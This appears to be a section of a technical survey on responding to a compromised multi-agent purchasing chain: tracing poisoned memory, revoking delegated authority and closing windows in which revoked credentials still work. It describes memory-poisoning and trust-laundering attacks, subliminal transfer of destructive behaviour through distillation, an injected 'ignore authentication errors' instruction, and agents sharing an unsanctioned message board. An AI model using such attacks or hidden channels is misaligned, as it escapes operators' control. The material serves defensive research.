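Louck tested TMA-NM on eight models against three ways of making untrusted text seem trustworthy: having the agent summarise it, having a trusted tool repeat it, and planting several copies that seem to confirm one another. The attacks succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 47% against a lineage defence modelled on MemLineage, and never against TMA-NM. Louck ran 192 trials of each kind of attack, so the true success rate of each against TMA-NM could still be as high as 2%. TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed.

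The comparison is somewhat unfair to MemLineage. Louck's lineage defence loses the link to a page when the agent paraphrases the page and then trusts the result. MemLineage's simplest setting would keep that link if the software had recorded what the agent retrieved. In a smaller test, a stricter version of Louck's defence, which refused anything of uncertain origin, stopped all the summarising attacks. It still let through 74% of the attacks that used a trusted tool, and it blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

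TMA-NM depends on the monitor labeling every channel correctly, and an attacker who controls two independent trusted sources can defeat its confirmation rule. Louck also leaves memory shared between agents out of scope, which excludes the step from A to B.

Fixing an entry's trust level by its origin seems safer for preventing a bad payment, but the links that MemLineage records are more useful for an investigation. Much of a purchasing agent's memory comes from suppliers' websites, so an "untrusted" label would cover a large share of A's entries, and O couldn't use it to identify which of them came from this note. An operator could reasonably use origin labels to control payments and recorded links to support recovery.

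### Tracing the note from A to B

With those links, O can trace the false note as follows:

1. Mark the note itself.
2. Mark every entry that A wrote while a marked entry was in front of the model, and repeat until there is nothing new to mark.
3. List every message, file and order that A produced from marked entries, and who received each one.
4. Repeat the search in each recipient's memory, starting from the time of receipt.
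5. For each agent, find the last snapshot from before its earliest mark.

A's earliest mark is at 09:00 on day 10, so its last clean snapshot is from 00:00 that day. B's earliest mark is at 15:00 on day 11, when it stored A's summary, so its last clean snapshot is from 00:00 on day 11. B's next snapshot, at 00:00 on day 12, contains the summary.

B's date is correct only if B received nothing else from A after the note arrived. If A had also sent B a message on the evening of day 10, B's last clean snapshot might be from day 10 as well. O can check this against the signed hashes of A's outputs, if A's deployer kept them. O also has to check whether any text from A's or B's affected orders entered P's memory. O cannot search D's memory, so it can only send D's deployer a list of the affected messages and ask what D stored.

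O should trace every action the note influenced, even where the note was a poor reason for it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. If O marked only the orders whose written justification cited the note, it would miss any that the note had influenced without being cited. Wang and colleagues also found few reports of systems protecting their traces against tampering, so an attacker may be able to erase part of the path.

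Marking everything in the model's context will also mark some harmless entries. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of agents, models and memory systems. The agent recalled the malicious content in 76% of attacks, but only 50% of attacks achieved their goal. Deleting every marked entry can also remove legitimate memories. After repairs, 86.3% of poisoned cases passed the check that the poison was gone, but only 62.5% passed the check that legitimate memories had survived. O should use the marks to decide what to inspect and which snapshots to rule out, and keep a copy of anything it removes.

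### Channels that nobody planned

O's list of recipients will be incomplete if agents exchange information outside their official messages. For example, A might save a supplier report in a shared folder, where B reads it the next day, and no message would record the transfer. The operator may not know such a channel exists. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared an unsanctioned message board before and during the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

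O should therefore start from what each agent could technically read and write, rather than from a diagram of which agents were meant to communicate. This includes shared folders, databases, caches and code repositories. If A could write to one of them after 09:00 on day 10 and another agent later read from it, O needs to examine what passed between them.

### Models trained on a compromised model's output

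Companies often train a smaller or cheaper model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. If the teacher was compromised, the effect may remain in the student after every memory and message is gone. A student can learn a false claim that appears in its training text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning.

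Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then filtered the lists, trained a student model on 10,000 of them, and asked the student for its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained a control student on the same kind of lists, written by a model that hadn't been given the instruction.

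The effect appeared in the models Qwen and Gemma but was almost absent in Ministral. It was stronger for politicians than for animals, and for some animals the preference fell. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could barely distinguish one teacher's lists from the control's, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

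Later work found that the effect depends heavily on how people train and use the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect depended strongly on the size of that addition, called its rank, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also weakened when the student's standing instructions changed. In one test with Qwen, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% with no instructions. The rate before training was 8.9%.

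In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that subliminal learning occurs because the teacher's instruction shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and training on its output shifts the student in nearly the same direction. Different models represent ideas differently, which would explain why the effect rarely passes between them. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with LoRA-style low-rank training.

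Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, obtained a result similar to the favourite-animal one, but with harmful actions. They trained a teacher model to prefer deleting files and accounts, had it carry out safe tasks, and discarded every record that mentioned deletion. A student model trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When the student could investigate before acting, 33.9% of its attempts ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original.

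Part of the increase came from the training itself. A control student, whose teacher had been trained in the same format to prefer reversible actions, chose destruction first in 6.9% of tasks and had destroyed something by the end of 11.2% of the longer attempts. The results also varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the ambiguous tasks. All the students used LoRA. Screening the data with another model did not reduce the effect.

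Dang and colleagues also saw an increase, from 16.2% to 25.5%, when a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student. This is weak evidence that traits pass between different models, because one of the three runs fell to 3.6% and that pair had no matching control.

A trait may even pass to a student model that never sees the other model's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students learned only from their own answers and the scores a judge model gave them. Some acquired the judge's trait, but the effect did not appear for other traits and students. A company tracing a compromised model's influence therefore needs to know which answers it graded as well as which training data it wrote.

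In the purchasing chain, the attacker changed A's memory and stole its key but did not alter its model. If someone trained another model on A's records from after 09:00 on day 10, the main risk is that the new model learned the false claim about the supplier directly. O should still list every model trained on those records, and should not clear one just because someone filtered its training data. If the attacker had also altered A's model, O would need to test those models for hidden behaviour.

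## Working out which agents lose authority

O learned whose memory to inspect by tracing the false note, but the links through which agents grant authority are different. For example, A's summary reached B, although A never gave B any authority. Before withdrawing any authority, O needs to work out which agents each withdrawal would affect.

### Delegation as a graph

In a delegation graph, an arrow from a party to an agent means that the party gave the agent authority. The purchasing chain has five arrows: O → A, O → B, A → P, B → P and P → D. An agent is reachable if a path of arrows leads from O to that agent.

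Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, use reachability to define who should lose authority when someone withdraws a set of links R from a graph G:

lost(R) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

The backslash means "leaving out", so the formula gives every agent that was reachable before the withdrawal except those still reachable afterwards. If O withdraws O → A, only A loses its authority, because the path O → B → P → D is intact. If O withdraws O → B instead, only B loses its authority, because P and D are still reachable through A.

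The definition assumes that one surviving path is enough for an agent to keep its authority. Databases have long used a similar rule. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a system in which users can pass on access to their tables. It defines revoking a grant as restoring the state that would exist if the grant had never occurred, so a user who has the same access from an independent source keeps it.

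### Withdrawing several grants at once

Suppose O distrusts both purchasing agents and withdraws O → A and O → B together. No path from O remains, so A, B, P and D all lose their authority. A program that calculated the effects of each withdrawal separately and combined the results would stop only A and B. It would leave P and D active because each calculation would still include the other grant.

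Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on random graphs, using 39,991 sets of two to four links that led to the same agent. Adding up the single results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets, and as many as five. The mistake is most likely after an attack, when people withdraw many grants at once. O can avoid it by passing the whole set to the formula, or by deleting each link from the graph before calculating the next withdrawal. Once O → A has been deleted, withdrawing O → B removes B, P and D.

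### Stopping too many agents or too few

Now suppose O keeps both grants and A's deployer withdraws only A → P. No agent loses all its authority, since O still authorises A, and P and D still receive authority through B. A subtree cut, which stops the recipient of the withdrawn link and every agent below it, would stop P and D anyway. This over-revocation would leave B unable to pay its suppliers, although B's own authority had not changed.

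Vault, HashiCorp's program for issuing and storing credentials, uses subtree cuts. When someone revokes a token, Vault also revokes every token created from it. This works for Vault's tokens because each has at most one parent, but the rule fails for an agent like P that has two.

The opposite error, under-revocation, leaves an agent with authority it should have lost. If O withdraws both grants but applies the change only to its own company's systems, it stops A, B and P, but D's company still has a valid delegation from P on file, so D can keep exchanging money. Liu and colleagues point out that common tools work within such boundaries. For example, an OAuth server revokes the tokens it issued, and SPIFFE replaces credentials within one organisation's domain.

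The PostgreSQL database has had errors that revoked too much and errors that revoked too little. Lane, in *Fix cascading privilege revoke to notice when privileges are still held*, corrected a fault dating from version 8.0. When a user lost one grant that let them pass on a privilege but still held another, PostgreSQL wrongly took the privilege away from everyone the user had given it to. Champion (2026), in *REVOKE's CASCADE protection doesn't work with INHERITed table owners*, reported a case in which a revocation left a dependent grant in place with nothing to support it.

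### Testing the definition on agent workflows

To see how often these errors would occur among agents, Liu and colleagues ran workflows built with the toolkit LangGraph. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which produced 500 traces containing 2,000 delegations in total. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had several parents, and in 8 of the 25, agents from different organisations shared an agent.

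They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a single link. A subtree cut stopped exactly the right agents in only 35.7% of cases. A cut limited to one organisation was right in 49.0%, and it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed into another organisation. In 320 withdrawals, the agent at the end of the link had another parent. The subtree cut wrongly stopped that agent all 320 times, and VERA's rule never did.

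Liu and colleagues used their own rule as the standard of correctness, so its score was perfect by definition. The 320 cases probably represent only about 16 different situations, since repeated runs of a cell produced the same graph. The more informative result is how often agents had several parents, though Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves. They also extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 contained a component with several parents. Those graphs show the order in which a program runs its steps, which is only indirect evidence of who delegates to whom.

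The calculation takes about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents, but it depends on a complete graph. If someone hid the link B → P, P would appear to have lost its authority when A's grant ended. VERA therefore has each agent's deployer sign a full list of the delegations the agent has accepted.

The thief who copied A's key could have delegated authority to an agent, X, that O has no record of, so O's list of revoked agents would not include X. A service that requires every caller to show a surviving path would still refuse X, because X's only path runs through A.

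### Where one surviving path is not enough

Some organisations require several approvals for one action. *Overlaying Governance* describes this as group delegation, which is valid only if, for example, two of three named parties approve. Liu and colleagues exclude such policies from their definition. The answers change considerably if P may pay only when both A and B have authorised it:

| Links withdrawn | Agents that lose authority if P needs A or B | Agents that lose authority if P needs both |
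|---|---|---|
| O → A | A | A, P, D |
| O → B | B | B, P, D |
| O → A and O → B | A, B, P, D | A, B, P, D |
| A → P | None | P, D |

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) handles both policies by listing, for each agent, the smallest sets of root grants that would authorise it. Call O's grant to A *a* and its grant to B *b*. If P needs either grant, its list is {a}, {b}. If it needs both, its list is the single set {a, b}. If there is a third grant, *c*, and P needs any two of the three, its list is {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c}. After a withdrawal, an agent can keep its authority only if at least one of its sets contains no withdrawn grant.

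Zhu and Wang also record which set each agent is using. If P is working under {a} when O withdraws *a*, P may not continue just because {b} exists. The system must make a new authorisation decision, move the unfinished task to {b} without changing what the task does, and sign a receipt for the change. Without this step, P could finish A's work on B's authority. D needs its own receipt unless the same change covers it.

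Authority can also be tied to a particular path, another case that Liu and colleagues exclude. A and B each authorised P to pay for their own orders, so P's path through B gives it no right to pay for A's. O can handle this by drawing a separate graph for each permission. In the graph for A's orders, the only path is O → A → P → D, so withdrawing O → A removes that permission from A, P and D without affecting the graph for B's orders.

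### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a list of current permissions, though it saves space, isn't enough to work out which agents lose authority when an authorisation is withdrawn. Consider two possible histories involving only O, A and P. In the first, O authorised A, and A authorised P. In the second, O also authorised P directly. The current permissions are the same in both, and so is who can reach whom. But if O withdraws O → A, P loses its authority in the first history and keeps it in the second.

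Such hidden differences multiply quickly. If O and four agents form a single chain, there are six possible shortcuts that skip one or more agents. Adding any combination of them leaves reachability unchanged, so 2⁶ = 64 different histories look identical today, but any two of them could produce different results after later revocations. With N agents, there are at least 2^(N(N − 1)/2) such histories.

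An exact system therefore has to store the direct grants, or something equivalent. For one permission and 1,000 agents, a list of who is authorised takes about 1,000 bits. Recording whether each possible direct grant exists takes about a million bits, but that is only 125 kilobytes, so storage is hardly an obstacle. The system also needs a rule for the grants downstream of a withdrawn one. If A → P is made inactive rather than deleted when O withdraws O → A, a new grant from O to A would reactivate it.

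Under Griffiths and Wade's rule, the system must also record when each grant was made. Suppose A authorised P on day 1, P authorised D on day 2, and B authorised P on day 3. If A then withdraws its grant, VERA's formula lets both P and D continue. Griffiths and Wade's rule lets P continue but stops D, because without A's grant P would have had nothing to pass on when it authorised D. They also let a grantor label a grant, so that withdrawing it ends anything passed on under that label, even if the recipient has the same right from someone else. O should decide which of these rules applies before an incident, since they give different results for the same graph.

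Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could track such histories. They wrote pairs of cases with identical current permissions but opposite correct answers after the same revocation, and counted a pair as solved only if the model got both cases right. GPT-5.6 solved 30 of 32 pairs when it saw the full history and none when it saw a short summary. The two cases in each pair had identical summaries, so no model could have solved the pairs from the summaries alone.

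Two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, then kept their own notes as grants and revocations arrived. Using these notes, Qwen solved 57 of 96 pairs and Gemma solved 61, compared with 94 and 88 when they received an exact record. The exact record would always have fit in the space for notes, so the models had lost or garbled information they had room to keep.

In another test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in each of two runs. All eight succeeded when the permission check was only advisory, and none did when a separate program enforced it. O should therefore keep both the record of grants and the program that enforces it outside the agents' models.

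### Should an agent under suspicion keep working?

When the alarm is raised, O has reason to distrust A but no evidence against P, and the graph shows a path to P through B. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, call a revocation weak if it leaves permissions from other grantors alone, as VERA's does, and strong if it overrides them. They also argue that how onward grants are treated should depend on the reason for revoking. Permissions that an employee gave to colleagues can reasonably stay in place when the employee moves to another job, but not when the employee is found to have abused those permissions.

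The case for letting P continue is that B's suppliers still need to be paid, and O has no evidence that P did anything wrong. People may also hesitate to revoke an agent's authority if doing so cuts off many others, just as they may hesitate if they would have to reissue signed orders, and any delay gives the attacker more time.

However, the agents on a surviving path may be unsound even though the path shows that P is authorised. B's memory contains A's summary, so B might ask P to pay the supplier in the false note, even though every authorisation is valid. O also probably won't know everything about the attack in the first few days.

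An attack in August 2025 illustrates the second problem. Attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to take data from companies' Salesforce accounts. On 28 August, Google confirmed that they had also stolen tokens for another product, Drift Email, and used them on 9 August to access e-mail in a very small number of accounts. Revoking only the tokens first linked to the attack would have left the Drift Email tokens working. Google revoked the stolen tokens and switched off the integration while it investigated. Salesforce disabled every connection to Salesloft's products until further notice, according to IT Brew (2025). HashiCorp's *Token authentication* describes a similar emergency measure for Vault, in which operators revoke every token issued through a login method that may be compromised.

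*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes restricting agents without revoking their credentials. The authority an agent may currently use can shrink, but it can never exceed the authority the agent received. Each branch of work is in one of three modes. Normal mode adds no restrictions, restricted mode allows a shorter list of actions, and jail mode allows only a few low-risk actions or none. The system ties every request to one path, and an agent cannot escape a restriction by picking another path. If a required report on an agent's condition is missing or out of date, the system denies the request.

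With this design, O could put A's branch in jail mode and B's in restricted mode. P could still look up A's orders but not pay for them, and could pay for B's orders within tighter limits. Khan and Syed have worked through such cases on paper but have not measured how the design performs. The design depends on another system to detect a problem with an agent. Jail mode limits only what an agent is allowed to do, so isolating the agent's program requires a separate sandbox.

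Graded restriction still seems the best choice for P, because P can make a delayed payment later, but O may never recover money sent to a fraudulent supplier. P could go on paying suppliers that B had used before day 10, provided their bank details have not changed, while a person approves everything else. O should also set a date for reviewing the restriction, or it may stay in force long after the investigation ends. If O finds the false claim in P's own memory, the deployers should withdraw A → P and B → P together, which stops both P and D.

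## Making the revocation take effect

Suppose O withdraws its grant to A at 10:05 on day 15, five minutes after the alarm. O's authorization server records the change immediately, but the suppliers and the bank, which ship the goods and move the money, may keep accepting A's authority for some time. The zombie window is the time after a revocation when the revoked agent's credentials still work.

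### How a revoked agent keeps acting

A supplier that checked A's token at 10:00 may have cached the result, so it accepts A's next order without checking again. Another supplier may check tokens offline by verifying the server's signature, which stays valid after a revocation. The tokens that P and D obtained through token exchange may also stay valid after A's token is revoked, unless the server links them to A's.

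Some work no longer depends on a token. A may have put an order in a queue at 09:50 for a supplier to process at 11:00, and P may have reserved money at the bank for a payment it hasn't yet completed. The supplier and the bank checked the agents' authority when they accepted these requests, and they might not check it again.

Even a prompt revocation can arrive too late. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, points out that an agent's request and the revocation of its authority can be in transit at the same time. If the agent sends an order just before the revocation is sent, nobody can guarantee which will reach the supplier first. The draft recommends that services check an agent's current authority each time it acts, instead of relying on a check at login.

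### Expiry, online checks, status lists and pushed events

The simplest way to end a token's use is to let it expire. The issuer gives the token a short lifetime and refuses to renew it after a revocation. With SPIRE's default tokens, a revoked agent could keep using its token for at most five minutes. A network failure doesn't extend this time, but it prevents healthy agents from renewing their tokens.

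To make a revocation take effect sooner, a service can check each token with the authorization server before acting on it, which OAuth calls introspection. The revocation then takes effect at the agent's next request, unless the service caches earlier results. If the service can't reach the server, it must either refuse every agent or accept tokens unchecked. Bucci and colleagues say that most systems accept them. They argue that a service should refuse unless someone has justified an exception in advance, such as for emergency access.

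With a status list, the service doesn't have to ask about every token. The issuer publishes a file with one bit for each credential and changes the bit when it revokes that credential. Services download the file, and the delay before a revocation takes effect depends on how long they keep each copy. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) puts this delay at seconds to an hour for the version standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium.

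Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a service subscribes to an issuer's events, and the issuer sends the service a signed message when, for example, it ends a session or changes a credential. This suits D's company, which has no reason to ask O's server about every request but could subscribe to O's revocations. The message doesn't disable anything itself, so the company still has to act on it. If the network fails, the company may not notice a missing event, because it also receives nothing when there are no events to report. A subscriber can request a test event to check that the connection works.

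| Method | Delay while the network works | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The token's remaining life | The revoked agent stops on schedule, but healthy agents cannot renew |
| Online check | Until the next request, or until a cached answer lapses | The service refuses everyone or accepts tokens unchecked |
| Status list | Until the service next downloads the list | The service relies on its old copy |
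| Shared Signals | Usually seconds | The event arrives late, and the service may not know it is missing |

O could combine these methods. The bank would check online before every payment, the suppliers would subscribe to events, and all tokens would expire within minutes so that a missed event did little harm.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Deochake proposes a credential that stops working unless the agent above it in the chain keeps sending signed signs of life, called heartbeats. In the purchasing chain, A could be the parent, P the child, and the bank the service that checks P's requests:

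1. A's deployer derives a private key for P from A's own key and issues P a credential. The credential contains a hash of P's identifier and the public key for A's heartbeats. The bank stores that public key in advance.
2. Every 10 seconds, A's runtime signs a heartbeat that contains the number of the current 10-second interval, and sends it to P.
3. When P wants to make a payment, the bank sends P a random challenge. P signs the challenge together with the latest heartbeat.
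4. The bank uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is no more than three intervals old. It then checks A's signature on the heartbeat, the link between P's credential and A's heartbeat key, and P's signature on the challenge.
5. To revoke the authority that P has through A, O shuts A down. A's runtime stops producing heartbeats, and the bank soon refuses P's requests without having received any message from O.

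The design gives each agent only one parent, so P would need a second credential, tied to B's heartbeats, to pay for B's orders. This credential would be useful because P could continue B's work after A's heartbeats stopped.

Deochake proves a limit on how long P can go on:

zombie window ≤ W + h + ε

W is the freshness window, the maximum age of a heartbeat the bank will accept. The heartbeat interval is h, and ε is the largest difference between A's runtime clock and the bank's clock. If W is 30 seconds, h is 10 seconds and both clocks are accurate, the limit is 40 seconds.

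Suppose A's runtime signs a heartbeat at 10:05:00 and O shuts A down one second later. The bank accepts that heartbeat during its own interval and the next three, so P can make payments until 10:05:40, 39 seconds after the shutdown. If O had shut A down at 10:05:09, P would have had only 31 seconds. If the bank's clock ran 30 seconds slow, the limit would rise to 70 seconds.

A one-hour token can keep working for 3,600 seconds after it is revoked, 90 times as long as 40 seconds. This assumes that no service checks the token online. A service that did would refuse the token at the next request, provided the network was working. Compared with SPIRE's five-minute tokens, 40 seconds would be an improvement by a factor of 7.5.

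The zombie window also covers only part of the time an attacker has, as Deochake acknowledges, because it starts when someone orders the shutdown. The attacker had A's key for 68 hours before the alarm, so cutting the zombie window from an hour to 40 seconds would have shortened the attacker's total time by about 1.4%. An attacker can still do damage in the last hour, since one who notices the shutdown may try to spend A's remaining 40 units at once.

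Deochake tested the design on a hierarchy of 49 GPT-4o-mini agents, with one root agent, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake stopped the root agent, the other 48 all lost access within 16 seconds. The theoretical limit for the test's settings was 20 seconds.

In a smaller test, Deochake stopped the agent in charge of five workers. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds that Deochake observed. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Another agent received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep working. With only a guardrail to stop it, the agent made 20 further calls. With heartbeats, all 10 of its attempts failed.

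These checks take little time. A complete authentication took 0.26 milliseconds in the faster of two implementations, and heartbeats added 0.71% to the time agents took to complete five sample tasks. For agents further down a chain, the service has to check signatures for every level above them. Deochake has not tested the design on real infrastructure spread over several regions.

### Where heartbeats fail

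Someone who steals A's heartbeat key can produce valid heartbeats after O has shut A down. O would then have to send every service a new key or tell it to reject the old one, which again depends on the network. Deochake therefore assumes that the heartbeat key is in secure hardware. A's identity key needs the same protection, because the design derives the heartbeat key from it. The attacker who copied A's signing key on day 12 could have computed the heartbeat key and kept P's credential valid.

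The same identity key yields the private keys of all of A's children, so the thief could also sign as P. P's signature on a payment request would then no longer show whether P or someone holding A's key had made it. Deriving keys this way also seems unsuitable between companies, because P's deployer would know D's private key, and D's company would have good reason to refuse that.

Stopping one child is harder than stopping all of them. Deochake suggests that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that child. But in the published protocol, a parent sends the same heartbeat to all its children. If O were the parent of A and B and stopped sending heartbeats to A, A could still get them from B or from anyone who could read B's traffic. A separate heartbeat key for each child would probably fix this, though the parent would have to sign more heartbeats.

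Finally, a service can't distinguish a revoked parent from a disconnected one. If the connection between A's runtime and P fails, the bank starts refusing P within about 40 seconds, although nobody has revoked anything. In a simulation with 100 agents and 10% of heartbeats lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. The simulation lost each heartbeat independently, whereas a real outage may block all of them for several minutes.

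A parent can sign heartbeats in advance to cover an outage, but P could also use them after a shutdown. Ten minutes' worth would extend the zombie window to roughly ten minutes. O might accept that for an agent that only looks up prices. For payments, a short interruption seems better than a long zombie window, as long as someone can approve urgent payments by hand.

### Why stopping the process proves little

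Heartbeats stop new requests, but they don't necessarily stop work that a service has already accepted. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an operator sees every sign of a successful shutdown and the agent's authority still produces another action. In the purchasing chain, it could happen like this:

1. At 10:04, P reserves 5 units at the bank for one of A's orders. P also puts a message in a queue, telling a separate program to complete the payment.
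2. At 10:05, O cancels A's task and receives an acknowledgement. O sees that A's process has exited, and revokes A's token.
3. At 10:07, the program reads P's message and completes the payment. The bank checked P's authority when it made the reservation, so it doesn't ask for a token again.

At 10:05, O correctly saw that A had stopped and its token no longer worked, but A's authority had already passed into the reservation and the message. The cancellation functions in MCP and A2A do not solve this, because both treat cancellation as a request to stop. An acknowledgement shows only that the other side received or attempted the cancellation, and the underlying work may continue.

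Stopping P altogether would also halt B's payments, so Zhu and Wang aim for "root-scoped quiescence", in which one withdrawn grant can no longer cause any new protected action, such as a payment. Work under other grants may continue.

### A cut, a fence and an account of every message

The protocol starts with a cut, in which O's ledger permanently retires the current epoch of O's grant to A. From then on, nobody can issue, pass on or widen authority under that epoch. The ledger also freezes two lists: the services where someone could still use the old authority, and the messages agents have already sent under it. The cut alone does not make the bank refuse requests that use the old authority.

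Each service on the list then installs a fence, which is an entry in its own log. From that entry on, the service refuses every request that relies on the retired grant. The bank has to check the fence both when it reserves the money for a payment and when it completes the payment. If it installs its fence at 10:06, it will refuse to complete the reserved payment at 10:07.

Between the cut at 10:05 and the fence at 10:06, the bank might still accept a payment for A. It issues a signed receipt for each one, so O knows which payments went through. The bank compares each payment only with the fence's position in its own log, so it doesn't need to synchronise its clock with O's. O will need the receipts again when it restarts A, because A could otherwise repeat those payments.

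O must account separately for messages in transit. P's deployer could truthfully report that P has nothing left to send, and D's deployer that D has no work waiting, while a request from P is still on its way to D. Every message therefore has a unique identifier. For each message on the frozen list, O needs exactly one final record showing that the recipient accepted it, that a fence rejected it, or that it expired. If the recipient accepted it, O must also account for the resulting work. Comparing totals would miss a lost message if another message was duplicated, because the two errors would cancel out.

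A verifier then reaches one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every service has a fence, and the evidence accounts for all earlier work and messages | The bank, the suppliers and D's company have all sent complete records |
| Not quiescent | Something can still act, or has acted, under the retired grant in a way that the evidence does not account for | A message from P to D has no final record |
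| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | D's company doesn't reply |

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If O finds a live payment at the bank and D's company has not responded, the verdict is "not quiescent". Waiting never turns either negative verdict into a positive one.

O's final answer could easily be "indeterminate". If D's company offers neither a fence nor a full list of its pending work, no outside observer can establish that D has finished. Zhu and Wang prove this by showing that two services could give O identical replies while only one still had a payment pending. O can reduce the risk if D needs O's bank to move the money, because the bank's fence would block the payment.

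A verdict of "quiescent" doesn't undo earlier actions, so payments that the bank accepted before its fence remain valid, and O would have to recover the money separately. The verdict also covers only the services on O's list, so a supplier that O forgot could still act on an old order.

### Testing the fences

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the protocol and ran 17 test cases. In the main comparison, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the shutdown began. In two cases they only cancelled the task. The worker acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still went through afterward. It also went through in one case with a cut but no fence. In two cases with both, the service refused the action.

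The fence also worked in two harder cases. In one, Zhu and Wang restarted the ledger after installing the fence, and in the other, a second process had loaded the ledger's state before the cut. The remaining cases included missing evidence, messages in transit and attempts to reuse a closed message. All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

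Only the fence stopped the late action, which makes the comparison useful, but the test suite is very small. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the expected results and the checker. Every service was a local stand-in, so no test involved a real bank, a network or another company. In a real deployment, each service would have to check the fence at the moment it acts and produce the required records. Few suppliers are likely to do that soon, though a company could start with its own payment system, where late actions cost the most.

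### What Cloudflare missed

A revocation also fails if someone leaves a credential off the list. On 18 October 2023, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, discovered an attack that it traced to a breach at Okta, which manages logins for other companies. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that a prompt response had contained the attack.

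The attackers had obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials, and the company meant to replace them all. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that it missed one access token and three service accounts (accounts for programs instead of people) because staff wrongly believed that nobody was using them. On 14 November, 27 days after Cloudflare had discovered the first attack, an attacker began testing them. The next day, the attacker used two of them to enter the company's internal wiki and bug tracker, and read pages including tickets about replacing secrets and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

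On 16 November, the attacker used one of the service accounts to create a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's. The new account would have kept working even if Cloudflare had disabled the service account. Six days later, the attacker installed remote-control software on the server.

An automated alert reached Cloudflare's security team at 16:00 on 23 November. The team disabled the service account at 16:35 and the false employee account at 17:23. The attacker was last known to be active at 10:44 the next morning, more than 18 hours after the team disabled the first account. The team removed the remote-control software at 11:59. Prince and colleagues report that the attacker reached no customer data or systems. Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined 4,893 systems.

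O should therefore revoke every credential that the attacker who compromised A could have reached, including those that seem unused. O also has to look for anything the attacker created with those credentials, such as new accounts, tokens or delegations, because these may keep working after the original credentials are revoked.

### What the Drift revocation left behind

The theft of Drift's tokens, described earlier, also shows that a late revocation can achieve little. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers took Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

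Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two products. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not mention the stolen tokens. A customer who followed the instructions would have restored the connection without knowing there was stolen data to investigate.

That investigation mattered because the attackers were searching the data for more credentials, including passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud. Revoking Drift's tokens had no effect on those credentials, so Larsen and colleagues advised customers to search their own Salesforce records for secrets and replace any they found.

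Salesloft also couldn't revoke every credential itself. According to its *Trust Center*, Salesloft invalidated the OAuth tokens by replacing the keys it managed centrally. But some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, and they had to revoke those keys within each service. O would face the same limit, because only D's company can cancel the keys it issued.

The attackers had first entered Salesloft's code repositories in March, about five months before they took the Salesforce data. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Salesloft, dates the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, which is more than two weeks after the first revocation.

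### Stealing the replacement keys

Trivy is an open-source tool that scans software for security flaws, and many companies run it automatically. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers took a powerful access token from the project in late February 2026. The developers replaced credentials on 1 March but missed some that still worked, and the attackers returned.

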